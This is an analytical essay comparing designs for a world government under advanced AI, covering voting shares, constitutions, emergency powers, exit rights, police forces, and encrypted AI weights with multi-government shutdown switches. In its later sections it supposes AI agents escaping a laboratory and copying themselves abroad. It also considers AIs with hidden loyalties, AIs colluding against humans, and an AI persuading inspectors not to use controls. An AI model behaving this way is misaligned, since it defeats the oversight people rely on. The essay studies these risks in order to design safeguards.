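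Excluding a country could also provoke it. Forethought accepts that its coalition is less likely than a UN project to include China, and that this could lead to a race or a war. Its plan would invite China to join later, and would leave Taiwan out of the founding members to make that easier. Countries that stayed outside but stopped training the largest models would get a share of the profits, access to some of the AI and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that kept training them would lose all AI-related trade.

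These offers might satisfy a country with no hope of building AGI. They are much less likely to satisfy China, which would have to stop its own work and trust a project in which its main rival held most of the votes. If the project gained the power to rule the world, no outsider could enforce the promise about sovereignty. The coalition's greatest weakness is therefore a practical one, that it could fail to end the race between the two leading competitors.

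Recent declines in established democracies are another reason for doubt. Nord and colleagues find that in 2025 the United States lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years, although its elections have so far stayed sound. Congress's ability to restrain the president fell by a third that year, to its lowest level in more than a century. They also list Britain among the countries becoming less democratic. A coalition that admitted only democracies would need a rule for expelling members that stopped being democratic, but it is hard to imagine eight small shareholders expelling the owner of 52%.

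Forethought replies that several governments are safer than one. Its simple model assumes a 20% chance that the leader of a democracy would want to make the project autocratic. If *n* countries must cooperate to do so, the chance falls to 0.2ⁿ, which is 0.16% for four countries. But under Forethought's voting plan, the United States makes ordinary decisions alone, so *n* is one and the chance stays at 20%. Major decisions need at least six countries, which reduces the chance to about 0.006% or less. The coalition's safety would therefore depend on whether a gradual takeover required a major decision at any point. The model also treats the leaders as independent, although V-Dem counts 44 countries becoming less democratic at the same time.

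A body that included all countries would not necessarily be safer. If seats were allocated by population, delegates from autocracies would hold 74% of them. Passing a law would take two-thirds, so they could do it without any democracy's consent. They would hold only about half the seats in a chamber of countries, so that chamber would be the main protection for democracies, even though it overrepresents small countries such as Iceland.

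### Who would speak for people under dictatorships?

A dictator who could appoint a country's delegates would in effect control all its votes. Dictators already appoint their countries' delegates to the UN, and *World Parliamentary Assembly*, a chapter on UN reform, notes that in many countries the government has no link to the people it rules. Advocates of a world parliament hope to avoid this problem by not letting governments choose the delegates.

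The UNPA Campaign admits that representing people without free elections would be "very difficult". It would still admit their countries, on these conditions:

- The national parliament supplies the delegates, including members of the opposition, and the government may not appoint them.
- The assembly may judge whether its own members are independent.
- Delegates sit with political allies from other countries and vote by secret ballot.
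- Governments may not track how delegates vote or recall them before their terms end.

The UNPA Campaign also hopes that working with democrats would influence delegates close to autocratic governments, and that holding an international post would protect opposition members at home.

The conditions could help in a country such as Turkey, where opposition parties sit in parliament. They would do little for China, whose legislature has no opposition party, or for Saudi Arabia, where the king appoints the national assembly. A delegate whose family lives under the regime may obey it even without a formal recall. If the world assembly used its power to reject delegates who were not independent, it would probably have to reject nearly all of China's, which would give China a good excuse to leave.

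Campaigners reply that most delegates would come from democracies, citing ratings by Freedom House and others. This was more plausible in 2005, when half of humanity lived in democracies. Democracy Without Borders, which supports the same campaign, now reports V-Dem's finding that 74% of people live in autocracies, and notes that four of the five most populous countries are autocracies. Democracies have 26% of the people and make up 49% of the countries that V-Dem graded, so a compromise between seats by population and equal seats per country would probably leave their delegates in a minority.

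A Chinese delegate who votes as Beijing wishes does no more harm than a Chinese ambassador while the assembly only gives advice, but that delegate's vote matters a great deal once the assembly can make laws. The secret ballot would also become harder to defend then. It protects delegates from a dictator, but it also prevents voters in democracies from finding out how their own delegates voted. If a parliament can close a data centre in a country, voters need to know which delegates to remove.

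## What would keep a world government within its legal powers?

Legal limits would probably slow the growth of a world government and make an abuse of power easier to recognise, but they couldn't stop a ruler whom officials and soldiers were willing to obey. The central governments of the United States and Switzerland have gained a lot of power, often during a crisis, without abolishing elections. The most difficult limit to design is a right to leave, because a country could use it to escape a tyranny or to build an AI that the federation had forbidden.

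Advocates have written whole constitutions, so we can examine their wording. *Preliminary Draft of a World Constitution* (Hutchins, Borgese and colleagues, 1948), written at the University of Chicago, proposed a "Federal Republic of the World" with power over taxes, money, trade and weapons. *World Peace through World Law* (1958), by the lawyer Grenville Clark and the Harvard law professor Louis Sohn, was a narrower plan that would have rewritten the UN Charter to disarm every country. Schwartzberg's *A Constitution for a Federal World Government* (2018) reworded a draft he had written in 1955. The most recent of these texts, Global Governance Forum's *A Second United Nations Charter* (2024), comes from a group of scholars and former officials who want to keep and strengthen the UN.

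### Listing the powers

Enumerated powers, a closed list of what a government may do, are meant to stop a government created for one purpose from taking over everything else. A court can strike down any law on a subject that isn't on the list. The draft by Hutchins and colleagues lists 19 powers and reserves the rest to "the several states or nations or unions thereof". But some of the 19 are very broad, such as the power to regulate all commerce "affected with federal interest". The draft also makes energy the common property of the human race and subordinates every use of it to the common good. That would cover kitchens as well as data centres, so a government with these clauses would seldom need to exceed its list.

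Clark and Sohn limited their plan to abolishing war. A federation's powers over AI could be as narrow, perhaps allowing it only to license training runs above a stated amount of computing, inspect the data centres large enough for them, and punish people who evade the rules. Judges can apply a computing threshold more easily than a broadly stated purpose. However, the threshold has to change as AI becomes cheaper to build, and whoever changes it controls how far the federation's power extends. Guerreschi's *Submittal to Future of Life Institute's "Call for proposed designs"* proposes a new organisation that would itself define "safe AGI" and regularly update the definition. Since the organisation could ban whatever was unsafe, it could widen its own powers without a formal amendment. Requiring national parliaments to approve each change would be safer, although the rules might then fall behind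 the technology.

Subsidiarity is meant to stop a world government from using its listed powers when it doesn't need to. Under the Global Governance Forum's draft, the UN could impose a global law only where states are "unable or unwilling to achieve similarly effective solutions". The word "unwilling" removes much of the protection, because a country that objects to a global rule is usually unwilling to adopt anything like it. For AI that may be the right result, since Country A's unwillingness to close its data centre is the problem. On most other subjects, it would let a majority override the countries that subsidiarity is supposed to protect.

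The European Union has tried a similar rule. Since 2009, national parliaments have been able to force the European Commission to reconsider a proposal if enough of them object that it breaches subsidiarity. They did so three times up to 2016, and the Commission withdrew one proposal and kept the other two. Up to 2025, the EU's Court of Justice had never annulled a law for breaching subsidiarity. Judges don't like to tell legislators which level of government would do a job better, and judges on a world court would probably be just as reluctant.

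### Dividing the government

Separate branches prevent one person from making the laws, carrying them out and judging disputes about them. Oughton, in *Outline of Professor Ronald Glossop's World Federation?*, summarises a federalist's proposal for an executive of five people from different regions, who would serve limited terms and take turns as chair. Schwartzberg proposes eleven members, with a new chair about every 33 days. A member who wanted to become dictator would have to win over or remove the others. A council of seven has governed Switzerland since 1848, so such an arrangement can last. A shared executive could be slow, though, in an emergency that develops within hours.

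Hutchins and colleagues preferred a single president, who would serve one six-year term. The president would also be chief justice and would appoint the 60 judges of the highest tribunal, 12 of them every third year. One president would therefore normally appoint 24 judges, or 40% of the total. Two-thirds of the legislature, called the Council, could veto an appointment, but two-thirds of the judges could overrule the veto. But the draft bars the president from judging disputes between the president and the Council. It also creates a Tribune of the People to defend minorities, who could force the Supreme Court to review a decision. The runner-up in the vote would become Tribune, so a majority couldn't simply choose who held the office.

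A world court is meant to prevent the government from judging its own powers, but this works only if people can bring cases to the court. The Chicago draft would let any person or group challenge a law. Under Schwartzberg's draft, the court could strike down acts of the legislature or the executive, but it could hear a case only if one of them approved, so a faction that controlled both could block every challenge. The International Court of Justice now needs states' consent to hear disputes between them. The Global Governance Forum would let it review the UN's own acts.

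Judges also need the executive to obey their rulings. In 1952 the US Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no power to seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War, and he returned them at once, even though he, not the court, commanded the army. A world court would depend in the same way on whoever controlled the world's police.

A bill of rights protects people even from laws that a legislature has properly passed. Schwartzberg would forbid any law that led to a violation of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which includes a right to regular elections. The Global Governance Forum would make the UN respect human rights "to the same extent and in the same manner" as states must. This is a weaker protection because, under the main international treaty on civil and political rights, states may suspend many of these rights, including privacy and the right to vote, in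 an emergency that threatens the life of the nation.

### Changing the constitution

These limits are only as strong as the rule for amending them. Under Schwartzberg's draft, two-thirds of the votes in the legislature could change anything, and the change would bind every member without any country having to ratify it. That majority could abolish the list of powers, the bill of rights and the right to leave all at once. Hutchins and colleagues made amendment harder by requiring two-thirds of the Council and of the tribunal to recommend it, and two-thirds of a separately elected convention to approve it at a session held every ninth year. Voters would often have time to replace the delegates before the final vote.

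According to Baratta's *The Clark-Sohn Plan*, Clark and Sohn's proposal would have made the UN Charter easier to amend "so that its powers could grow". This weakens the assurance that their plan was minimal. Advocates can't convincingly tell opponents that a world government would stay small while telling supporters that it could expand later.

Making a charter very hard to amend creates a different risk, that people will bypass the amendment rule. The American states could amend their first constitution only by unanimous consent, so the convention of 1787 wrote a new one that needed just nine ratifications. According to Democracy Without Borders, this inspired the drafters of the Second Charter, because a single veto can block an amendment to the present UN Charter. But if reformers may replace a charter because its amendment rule gets in their way, a later majority may do the same to get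 rid of a bill of rights.

### An AI emergency

Suppose AI agents escape from a laboratory and copy themselves onto computers in many countries. The executive of a world federation asks for the power to search every data centre and to suspend elections until the danger has passed. Hutchins and colleagues wrote detailed rules for emergencies, which would apply as follows:

1. The Chamber of Guardians, made up of the president and six members of the Council, proposes a state of emergency.
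2. Two-thirds of the Council and two-thirds of the tribunal must agree.
3. The emergency lasts for up to six months. The same bodies can renew it by the same majorities, as often as they like.
4. To end it early, the Guardians propose this and simple majorities confirm it. If the Guardians delay too long, three-quarters of both bodies can end it without them.

The judges would probably grant part of the request to search data centres. The draft forbids any law that permits "arbitrary seizure or search", even in an emergency. Inspecting every data centre above a published size, only for the escaped agents, is arguably not arbitrary, but reading the files of everyone who stores data there would be. The executive would get most of what it needed to find the agents, provided the judges took the word "arbitrary" seriously.

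Elections have less protection. An emergency can suspend the rights of citizenship, which presumably include voting. The Guardians can also propose giving the president powers "beyond those assigned to him by this Constitution", again with the consent of two-thirds of both bodies. Neither clause exempts election dates or the president's six-year term. A president in the last months of that term would have a strong motive to interpret both clauses broadly. One more sentence would close this gap by providing that no emergency may extend a term of office or postpone an election beyond a fixed number of days.

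Forbidding all election delays would be unwise, because escaped AI agents might make an honest count impossible. Postponing elections doesn't always lead to dictatorship either. Britain held no general election between 1935 and 1945. Parliament extended its own life a year at a time during the war, and voters then removed Churchill from office. But the United States held a presidential election in 1864, during its civil war, so a government that asks for a long delay should have to explain why it can't do the same.

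The renewal of emergencies is the weakest part of the design. Slightly more than a third of the Council, or of the judges, could block a renewal. If each renewal had a 50% chance of passing, emergencies would last a year on average, but a 95% chance would raise the average to ten years. An AI emergency could easily keep being renewed, because nobody could prove that the last copy of an escaped agent was gone. The Guardians may keep their technical and strategic decisions secret, so the Council might have to vote on evidence that the executive had selected.

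Guardians who had overspent would also have a personal reason to prolong an emergency. They could spend money without prior approval while it lasted, but the Council would audit them once it ended. If the Council refused to approve the spending, they could face impeachment and prosecution.

Time limits protect people only while those who vote on renewal are free to refuse. The Enabling Act of 1933, which let Hitler make laws without parliament, was due to expire after four years. A parliament with no opposition members renewed it in 1937 and 1939. Even in a democracy, renewal can become routine. Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and American presidents have kept renewing it for more than 45 years.

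South Africa's constitution has a better rule. A simple majority of the National Assembly can extend an emergency the first time, but later extensions need 60%. A world constitution that started with a two-thirds threshold could raise it to 75% and then 80%. A small minority might then end emergency powers while they were still needed. This would matter less if the federation's ordinary powers already included inspecting large data centres, with warrants and a right of appeal, because inspectors could keep working after the emergency powers lapsed.

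Schwartzberg's proposal includes no power to suspend rights or elections. Each country would choose its delegates under its own laws, so there would be no world election for the executive to cancel. An executive that wanted more power would have to break the constitution openly. That would warn everyone, but in a real disaster officials might decide they had no choice but to break it, which would set a precedent for the next executive.

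### Do federal limits last?

In his Cato Institute essay, Somin doubts that such limits would hold, arguing that constitutional safeguards "routinely buckle and break" in crises that seem to demand central control. He says the central government has tended to expand in federations such as the United States, Canada and Australia. Politicians also practise what he calls "fair weather federalism", defending states' powers only when it suits their party. He concedes that federalism has often kept governments less centralised than they would otherwise have become.

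The American record mostly supports him. Federal spending was about 2% of the economy in 1913 and about 23% in 2024. Much of the increase came in wars and depressions, and spending never fell back to its earlier level. The list of federal powers hardly changed, but judges came to read it differently. In 1942 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress's power to regulate commerce between the states let it limit the wheat a farmer grew to feed his own animals. The list still has some force. In 1995 the court struck down a federal ban on guns near schools because it had too little to do with commerce.

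Switzerland has kept tighter control. Any amendment to its constitution needs a majority of voters nationwide and a majority in more than half of the cantons, the Swiss states. The federal income tax began as a wartime measure and still exists, but voters must periodically renew the government's authority to collect it, which now runs until 2035. In 1939, however, parliament gave the government almost unlimited powers, some of which it was still using years after the war. Voters ended this in 1949 against the government's advice, but with less than 51% in favour, so Switzerland came close to being one of Somin's examples.

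The EU looks like the best counterexample, at least judging by its budget, which after almost 70 years is only about 1% of its members' combined income. In 2000 its court also struck down a ban on tobacco advertising because the treaties didn't authorise it. But in 1964 the same court had ruled that European law overrides national law, although the treaties contained no such rule. And during the pandemic in 2020, the members agreed to borrow €750 billion together, something many of them had long resisted. The members' control of their own armies and police, and their freedom to leave, are probably the strongest restraints on the EU. A federation with those restraints could not close Country A's data centre if Country A refused.

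These cases support Somin's claim that central power grows, especially in crises, but they don't show that this growth leads to tyranny. The US government became far larger in the twentieth century, and millions of Americans became freer because of it. Oughton mentions southern governors, who gradually realised after 1954 that they could be arrested if they didn't desegregate their schools. But the three cases are a favourable sample. Germany's 1919 constitution was also federal, and Hitler abolished the state parliaments within about a year of taking office.

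#### The advocates' reply

Glossop, the federalist whose book Oughton outlines, thinks national governments are large partly because there is no world government. The US federal government gained many of its powers to compete with other countries in war and trade. A world federation would have no foreign enemies, so it would lack one of the main causes of growth. This answers the American evidence well, since the two world wars did so much to enlarge the federal government. But governments can also gain powers in emergencies that involve no foreign enemy. The EU's joint borrowing followed a pandemic, and an escaped AI could be an emergency for the whole world.

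Advocates also compare today's argument over world government with the American debate of 1787 and 1788. The Anti-Federalists feared that the proposed federal government would become a tyranny and complained that its constitution had no bill of rights. The Federalists at first replied that it didn't need one, because the government would have only the powers the constitution listed. Several states ratified the constitution but asked for amendments, and the first ten, the Bill of Rights, took effect in 1791. Advocates conclude that the critics improved the federation, and that people who fear a global dictatorship should likewise help write the safeguards for a world government.

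The comparison is fair as advice about how to argue, but it supports both sides on whether safeguards work. An Anti-Federalist writing as "Brutus" predicted that federal judges would interpret the government's powers ever more broadly at the expense of the states, and to a large extent they did. The Americans also took a smaller risk than people forming a world government would. They shared a language and a political tradition, as Glossop's critics point out, and people could leave for other countries if the experiment failed.

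### The right to leave

Several of the oldest and best-known designs do not let members leave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Saint-Pierre's league of princes as "perpetual and irrevocable". Hutchins and colleagues called their republic "indivisible and one", and Oughton treats a commitment to stay as part of what makes a union a federation. The reason is that if members could leave whenever they disliked a decision, the federation could enforce only what each of them already accepted.

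AI makes this problem worse, because one departure could be enough to cause a disaster. Suppose ten countries could build superintelligence, and each has a 0.5% chance a year of leaving to do so. The chance that at least one leaves within 20 years is about 63% (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). North Korea shows how this might happen. It announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a bomb in October 2006.

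Without a right to leave, however, people in a member country would have no lawful way out if the federation became a dictatorship. Even a written right to leave may not help them. The Soviet constitution guaranteed each republic the right to secede, but no republic could safely use it until the central government was failing.

Schwartzberg offers the most detailed compromise. For ten years after joining, a country could leave just by declaring it. After that, it would need to win a majority in a referendum supervised by the federal government and persuade the World Court that it had a "just cause". A country that left would still have to honour all agreements "bearing on the welfare of remaining member nations". A ban on superintelligence would surely count as such an agreement, so the country could take back control of its taxes, trade and courts but would still be bound by the limits on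 AI.

The timing of these exit rules works badly both for escaping tyranny and for controlling AI. Leaving is easiest in the first ten years, when the federation has had the least time to become oppressive and a race to superintelligence might still be under way. Later, when tyranny is more likely, a country would need approval from the federation's own court and would have to trust the federation to run the referendum on leaving. For AI, it would make more sense to require long notice from the start and let a foreign or independent body supervise the vote. If a forbidden project would take 18 months, two years' notice would give inspectors time to remove or seal the largest computers before the country left.

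The continuing obligation has a weakness, which is that somebody must inspect the country after it has left. If the federation does this, a dictator who controlled it could use the inspections to spy on the country or as a pretext for attacking it. The inspectors would therefore need to belong to a separate body that countries inside and outside the federation fund and govern together. Its powers would have to be narrow enough that a country could submit to them without submitting to the federation. If the federation became a dictatorship, it might also stop admitting inspectors to its own data centres. The countries that had left would then need to be released from the ban, or they would be defenceless against a dictator with superintelligence.

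Under the Global Governance Forum's draft, leaving the UN would offer a country little protection from an oppressive world government. The draft's chapter on membership lets the UN expel a country but gives countries no right to withdraw. It would also extend the UN's rules to non-members when peace or "sustainability and well-being" require it, whereas the present Charter extends its principles to them only for the sake of peace and security. A country that left would still be subject to a ban on dangerous AI, but also to any other rule that the UN could connect with well-being. A clause that bound former members only on AI, using a definition they had accepted before they joined, would leave them much freer.

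The breakup of the Soviet Union in 1991 is one encouraging precedent for leaving a union without keeping its most dangerous technology. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had thousands of Soviet nuclear weapons on their territory, and by the end of 1996 they had given them all up in return for money and promises that the great powers would respect their borders. They couldn't easily have used the weapons, since Moscow held the launch codes, whereas a country with its own data centres might be in a stronger position. Russia, one of the powers that made the promises, invaded Ukraine in 2014 and again in 2022. A country asked to give up its most powerful AI when leaving a world federation would want a better guarantee than Ukraine received.

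## Who would control its police, weapons and AI systems?

A constitution can forbid a president to cancel an election, but if one office commands all the armed force in the world, nobody outside it can enforce the ban. Designers of world governments have tried to prevent this by dividing command of soldiers, keeping the worst weapons out of everyone's hands and, more recently, requiring several governments' consent before anyone changes how a powerful AI behaves. These measures would make it harder for one person to seize control, but most of the newer ones depend on AI that reliably follows its instructions. Nobody has yet shown how to build such AI at the level of ability that would matter most.

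### A world police force

Clark and Sohn wanted every country to disarm and the UN to have a force of its own. Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff (2020), in *Completing the Collective Security Mechanism of the Charter*, updated their plan. The new version has a standing force of 600,000 to 1.2 million professionals, backed by a reserve, and several rules to stop one country or commander from taking it over:

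- Members join voluntarily, declare loyalty to the UN and may not take instructions from their own governments.
- No country's citizens may make up more than 5% of the force, of its land, sea or air branch, or of any branch's officers.
- Units mix nationalities as far as possible, and no unit of more than 100 people may come from a single country.
- A committee of five, whose terms end in different years, controls the force directly. The UN's Executive Council appoints the committee and can give it instructions.
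- The General Assembly decides when to use force, or authorises the Council to decide.

Lopez-Claros and colleagues estimate that 800,000 soldiers would cost about $150 billion a year, or $21 per person on Earth, compared with $234 under the present system.

The plan works only if countries disarm, because even at its largest the force would be smaller than today's US armed forces, which have about 1.3 million people on active duty. Until the force was strong enough, the Assembly would have to direct national armies instead. It would have to order other countries' troops to close Country A's data centre, for example, and their governments might refuse. Once countries had disarmed, Country A could no longer resist the force, but no country could stop the force's commanders if they turned against the governments they served.

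The nationality limits would make such a coup harder. A plotter who wanted the support of half the officers would need people from at least ten countries. If committee members served five-year terms, a faction that controlled the Council would also need about three years to appoint a majority of them. But foreign soldiers may be more willing than local troops to fire on residents, who would be strangers to them. In 1989 a Chinese general refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and the government brought in units from other regions. The UN could also exceed the limits on nationality and size in an extreme emergency, which is when a coup is most likely.

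All these rules were written for people. If the force replaced its soldiers with robots that ran the same program, a limit on nationalities would no longer divide control of the force, because whoever controlled the program would control all the robots.

The Harvard Crimson's *U.N. Police Force With Atom Power Favored by Sohn* (1955) reports that Sohn wanted the force to have enough atomic weapons to offset any bombs that big powers hid from inspectors. By the same reasoning, a world authority would need its own superintelligence in case somebody had hidden one. That would protect the authority against cheats, but it would also give much more power to anyone who seized control of the authority.

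### Restraint without a central force

In *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* (2024), the political scientist Daniel Deudney proposes avoiding a world army. He recounts that early supporters of a world state suggested many checks on its power, but none seemed strong enough to rely on. He would have countries restrain one another through successive steps of disarmament, rather than build a powerful state and then look for ways to control it.

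Deudney's union would work roughly like this:

1. Members count all the uranium and plutonium that could fuel a bomb, stop making more plutonium and reduce the enrichment of uranium.
2. They dismantle every deployed nuclear weapon. Nobody may have one, including the union.
3. Each member keeps the means to rebuild some weapons at isolated, heavily defended sites. The sites are alike in every country, and members monitor one another's.
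4. More than one authority must agree before a country can use a nuclear weapon. Members write matching rules into their own constitutions.
5. Courts can try any individual who breaks the rules, including a head of state.

The union would have almost no armed force of its own, and members could leave. The time it takes to rebuild weapons would deter countries from cheating, because the others would see a country rearming and rebuild their own weapons in the meantime.

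Campbell Craig, in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, doubts that this can work without a strong central state. He was answering Deudney's earlier writing, but his two main objections also apply to the 2024 version. First, he argues that nuclear weapons are small and easy to hide, so a union that prevented cheating would need much of the power Deudney wants to deny it. Second, he argues that only the United States could lead such a project, and that Russia and China would reject it as American rule, as Stalin rejected the Baruch Plan. Craig thinks only a world state with a monopoly on war-making weapons would solve the problem. But he accepts that countries won't join a world state that one of them dominates, so his second objection is also a problem for his own solution.

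A similar union for AI would forbid everyone to run systems above a certain level. Members would disperse or seal their advanced chips so that assembling a large data centre took months of visible work. Craig's point about hiding is weaker here, as long as the most capable AI needs huge numbers of chips. But Deudney's deterrent is weaker too. A country gains little by rebuilding its bombs if every other country rebuilds at the same speed, whereas a rush to build superintelligence would restart the race the union was supposed to prevent, and finishing a month early might be decisive. Members would have to stop the first country to cheat before it finished, which again requires somebody with enough force to do it.

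### Writing a constitution into an AI

If a world authority used powerful AI, controlling the AI could matter more than controlling the soldiers. An AI developer can write a document, often called a constitution or model specification, that describes how the AI should behave and whose instructions take priority. In one common method, the AI produces answers, people or other AI systems judge how well they fit the document, and training makes the better answers more likely. The result is stored in the AI's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the trained model.

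Changing an AI's constitution, unlike changing a country's, has little effect until someone retrains the AI. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can also retrain it without changing the document. Rules about who may amend the document are therefore useless unless they also cover who may use the weights and computers.

Ordinary people can help write such a constitution. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) cites research in which publicly deliberated constitutions guided AI as effectively as those designed by experts. Deciding who may change the constitution later is harder. If the project's governing board has the final say, as Forethought expects, it could interpret the constitution however it liked and would hardly need to amend it.

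Forethought's plan for a coalition of democracies treats limits on the AI's constitution, such as a ban on loyalty to any single country or person, as a major decision. Under the plan, six of the nine founders must agree to major decisions, but the draft treaty omits this condition and requires only two-thirds of the votes. The American share of the votes could grow beyond two-thirds, so the United States might be able to rewrite the AI's constitution alone. The treaty itself needs to include the condition about founders.

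### Dividing control among governments

A vote protects the other founders only if the United States can't ignore it. Forethought would put half of the project's data centres in the United States and half in other founding countries, and give the leaders of all nine founding countries access to switches that shut the centres down. It would also encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could unlock them without the consent of six founders.

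Mathematicians have a standard way to divide a secret like this. Just as two points determine a straight line, six points determine a more complicated curve, a polynomial of degree five. Each founder receives one point on the curve, and the key is the curve's height at an agreed place. Any six founders can work out the curve and read off the key, but five learn nothing about it, because a curve through their points could have any height at that place.

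The United States and the four founders that already share intelligence with it would hold five of the six parts needed to unlock the weights. The other four founders all depend on the United States for their defence. Any four founders could keep the weights locked by refusing, but these four might find it hard to refuse their main protector.

Encryption also protects a stored copy much better than a running one. Computers normally have to decrypt the weights to use them, and American troops could seize the data centres in the United States while the AI was running. Forethought includes the switches for this case, but soldiers who held the building could try to disconnect them. A safer switch would stop the computers unless they kept receiving permission from abroad, but a damaged cable might then shut down an AI that hospitals or power stations relied on.

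The number of governments needed to stop the AI also matters. Suppose each of the nine independently has a 5% chance every year of trying to shut it down for a bad reason, such as to win a trade dispute. If any one government can do it alone, the chance of a bad shutdown is about 37% a year (1 − 0.95⁹). If two must agree, it falls to about 7%. But two governments would also take longer to stop an AI that was escaping. One reasonable compromise would let a single government pause the AI for a few days, require two to keep it off, and require six to change its constitution.

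### AI systems that refuse orders and watch one another

Dividing control among governments does little if they let one executive run the AI from day to day. Jordan Ezra Fisher's *Liberty by Design* (2025) addresses this problem in the United States. Fisher would require every AI the government uses to refuse unconstitutional orders, as American soldiers must, and to follow the courts' interpretation of the constitution.

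Fisher also explains in a short story why refusal is not enough, since an AI can apply the law perfectly and still serve a tyrant who controls the facts it receives. A president orders the FBI's AI to build a case against his political opponents, and it refuses. He then tells it that one of them is a terrorist working with an enemy, which would be a lawful reason to investigate. The AI agrees, and a foreign AI plants the evidence for it to find.

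In the story, Congress prevents the abuse because it has its own AI. Fisher's design gives the legislature several powers:

- Its AI can see every instruction the executive's AI receives, every answer and the reasoning in between.
- By law, it has as much computing power as the executive.
- It reports anything suspicious to a small committee of elected members and keeps the rest secret.
- The legislature can quickly stop paying for the executive's computers.

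The courts would have AI systems too. In a world federation, the assembly and the world court could keep their systems in different countries from the executive's, so that one army could not seize them all. The power to stop payments would be weaker in a federation than Fisher suggests, because an executive with a robot army might not need to pay anyone. If the machines obeyed the courts, it would also matter more who appoints the judges, because whoever controlled a majority of the world court could decide which orders the machines refused.

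All this assumes that the legislature can trust its own AI. Fisher proposes a "trust relay", in which people check the first highly capable systems and those systems then check the next ones. If one system were untrustworthy, none of the later ones could be trusted, so several independently built AIs would inspect one another. Fisher thinks the checks have to start before AI takes over building AI.

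Suppose three AIs inspect a new system for a hidden loyalty, and each has a 10% chance of missing it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is only 0.1% (0.1³). Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that none of them can detect this kind of loyalty, perhaps because their makers trained them in similar ways. The chance that all three miss it rises to about 5.1%, and adding more inspectors of the same kind would barely reduce it.

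### An arrangement with an end date

Forethought's draft treaty for the coalition is an interim arrangement, to be replaced within five years of AGI and by 2045 at the latest. If it were unclear whether AGI had arrived, an expert committee would decide. Forethought argues that designing a good world government for an age of superintelligence is very hard, and that people will do it better after more thought and with AI's help.

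The precedent is Intelsat, the organisation that built and ran the first global system of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States could have built the system alone, but it wanted a quick victory in the space race and goodwill in developing countries. So in 1964 it signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia.

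| | Interim agreements (1964) | Definitive agreements (1973) |
|---|---|---|
| US share of votes | 60.1% at first, never below 50.5% | No more than 40% |
| Who managed the system | COMSAT, an American company | Intelsat itself, after a transition until 1979 |
| Separate regional systems | Not allowed | Allowed under a set procedure |

Under the interim rules, the United States could block anything, but important decisions also needed the support of members with another 12.5% of the votes. For some decisions, including budgets and contracts, that requirement fell to 8.5% if there was no agreement after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5% between them, so the Europeans alone could delay such a decision but not block it.

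Intelsat shows that a dominant country can agree to give up control of an important technology and then do so. The interim agreements obliged the United States to call a conference on permanent terms. Talks began in 1969, the year the satellites first covered the whole globe, and the new agreements took effect in 1973.

But the United States gave up fairly little by keeping the promise. Everyone expected its technical lead to shrink, and the decisions it cared about most, especially the choice of satellite, came early, so by 1973 it had most of what it wanted. The lead of a country in charge of superintelligence might instead grow as the end date approached, and Forethought accepts that the country might then be less willing to make such a trade. The other members would also be losing their ability to put pressure on it. The Netherlands can threaten to withhold the machines that make advanced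 chips, but that threat would matter little once a superintelligence could design replacements.

A date in a treaty is therefore not enough, and Forethought's draft doesn't settle what happens if the members miss it. If the old rules simply continue, the United States gains by stalling. Several changes would give it more reason to accept the end date:

- **Let the powers expire.** The founders could set the AI to stop on the end date unless six of them unlocked it again. Delay would then cost the United States its AI as well as everyone else's.
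- **Transfer power early.** The American share of the votes could start to fall before AGI, on a fixed schedule, while other countries still control parts of the chip supply.
- **Separate money from votes.** The Intelsat negotiators had to protect members' investments. The United States could likewise keep its share of the profits after it lost its majority.

The first change would be the strongest if the locks worked and no secret copy existed. Without such locks, whether people in power respect an end date depends on their character and on what others can do to them. Rost gives the example of Cincinnatus, whom the Romans appointed dictator in 458 BC to handle a military crisis. A dictator could serve at most six months, and Cincinnatus resigned after about sixteen days. Rost thinks the custom worked because a dictator's advantage was limited and other Romans could punish one who stayed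 past his term. Four centuries later, Julius Caesar, who had an army loyal to him, became dictator for life.

### Would the checks fail together?

Rost's main argument, published in April 2026, concerns a government in which the AI itself has authority. Rost examines a single superintelligence with a limited task, such as checking that countries obey a treaty. Human institutions keep all other powers, can override the AI or end its role, and must renew its mandate periodically. Rost tests this arrangement on six dimensions.

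| Dimension | What it requires | Rost's view of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | People can judge the reasons for its decisions | Needs new political theory |
| Accountability | It must explain itself and face consequences | Technical progress might solve it |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Technical progress might solve it, but this is disputed |
| Non-domination | People can effectively contest its power | Needs new political theory |
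| Subsidiarity | It acts only where lower levels of government can't | Better design might repair it |
| Institutional resilience | If it fails, the rest of government keeps working | Better design might repair it |

Subsidiarity, the principle that a higher authority should do only what lower ones can't do as well, would fail because a very capable AI could do almost any job better than a national government. Rost suggests a constitution that is hard to change, in case legislatures hand the AI more and more tasks; emergency rules written in advance, in case it exceeds its powers in a crisis; and an independent body to settle where its powers end, in case the boundaries of its task are vague. Several AIs with different aims could also check one another, so that the system didn't depend on one.

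Rost also argues that checks which are independent among humans may fail together under such an AI. A central bank can keep its discussions secret and still have to answer a legislature's questions, and politicians can replace its governor if the answers are poor. Each check can make up for a weakness in another, but all of them require people who can tell whether the bank is doing its job. If nobody can follow an AI's reasoning or judge its results, publishing the reasoning doesn't help, its answers prove nothing, and nobody knows when to punish it. Legitimacy, accountability and non-domination then fail for the same reason.

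The argument is persuasive about a single AI that nobody can evaluate, but people may be in that position less often than it implies. Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, as with a crossword. Inspectors can also count chips or cut the power to a data centre without understanding the AI's reasoning. These physical controls should remain effective longer than hearings and reports as the gap in intelligence between AI and people grows, though a capable enough AI might persuade the inspectors not to use them.

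Rost sets aside the case of several superintelligences that check one another, which is close to Fisher's proposal. An assembly whose AI was as capable as the executive's could understand much more than its human members alone, but they would still have to trust their AI's findings. If both AIs had the same hidden flaw, or cooperated against humans, the formal separation of powers would not work in practice.

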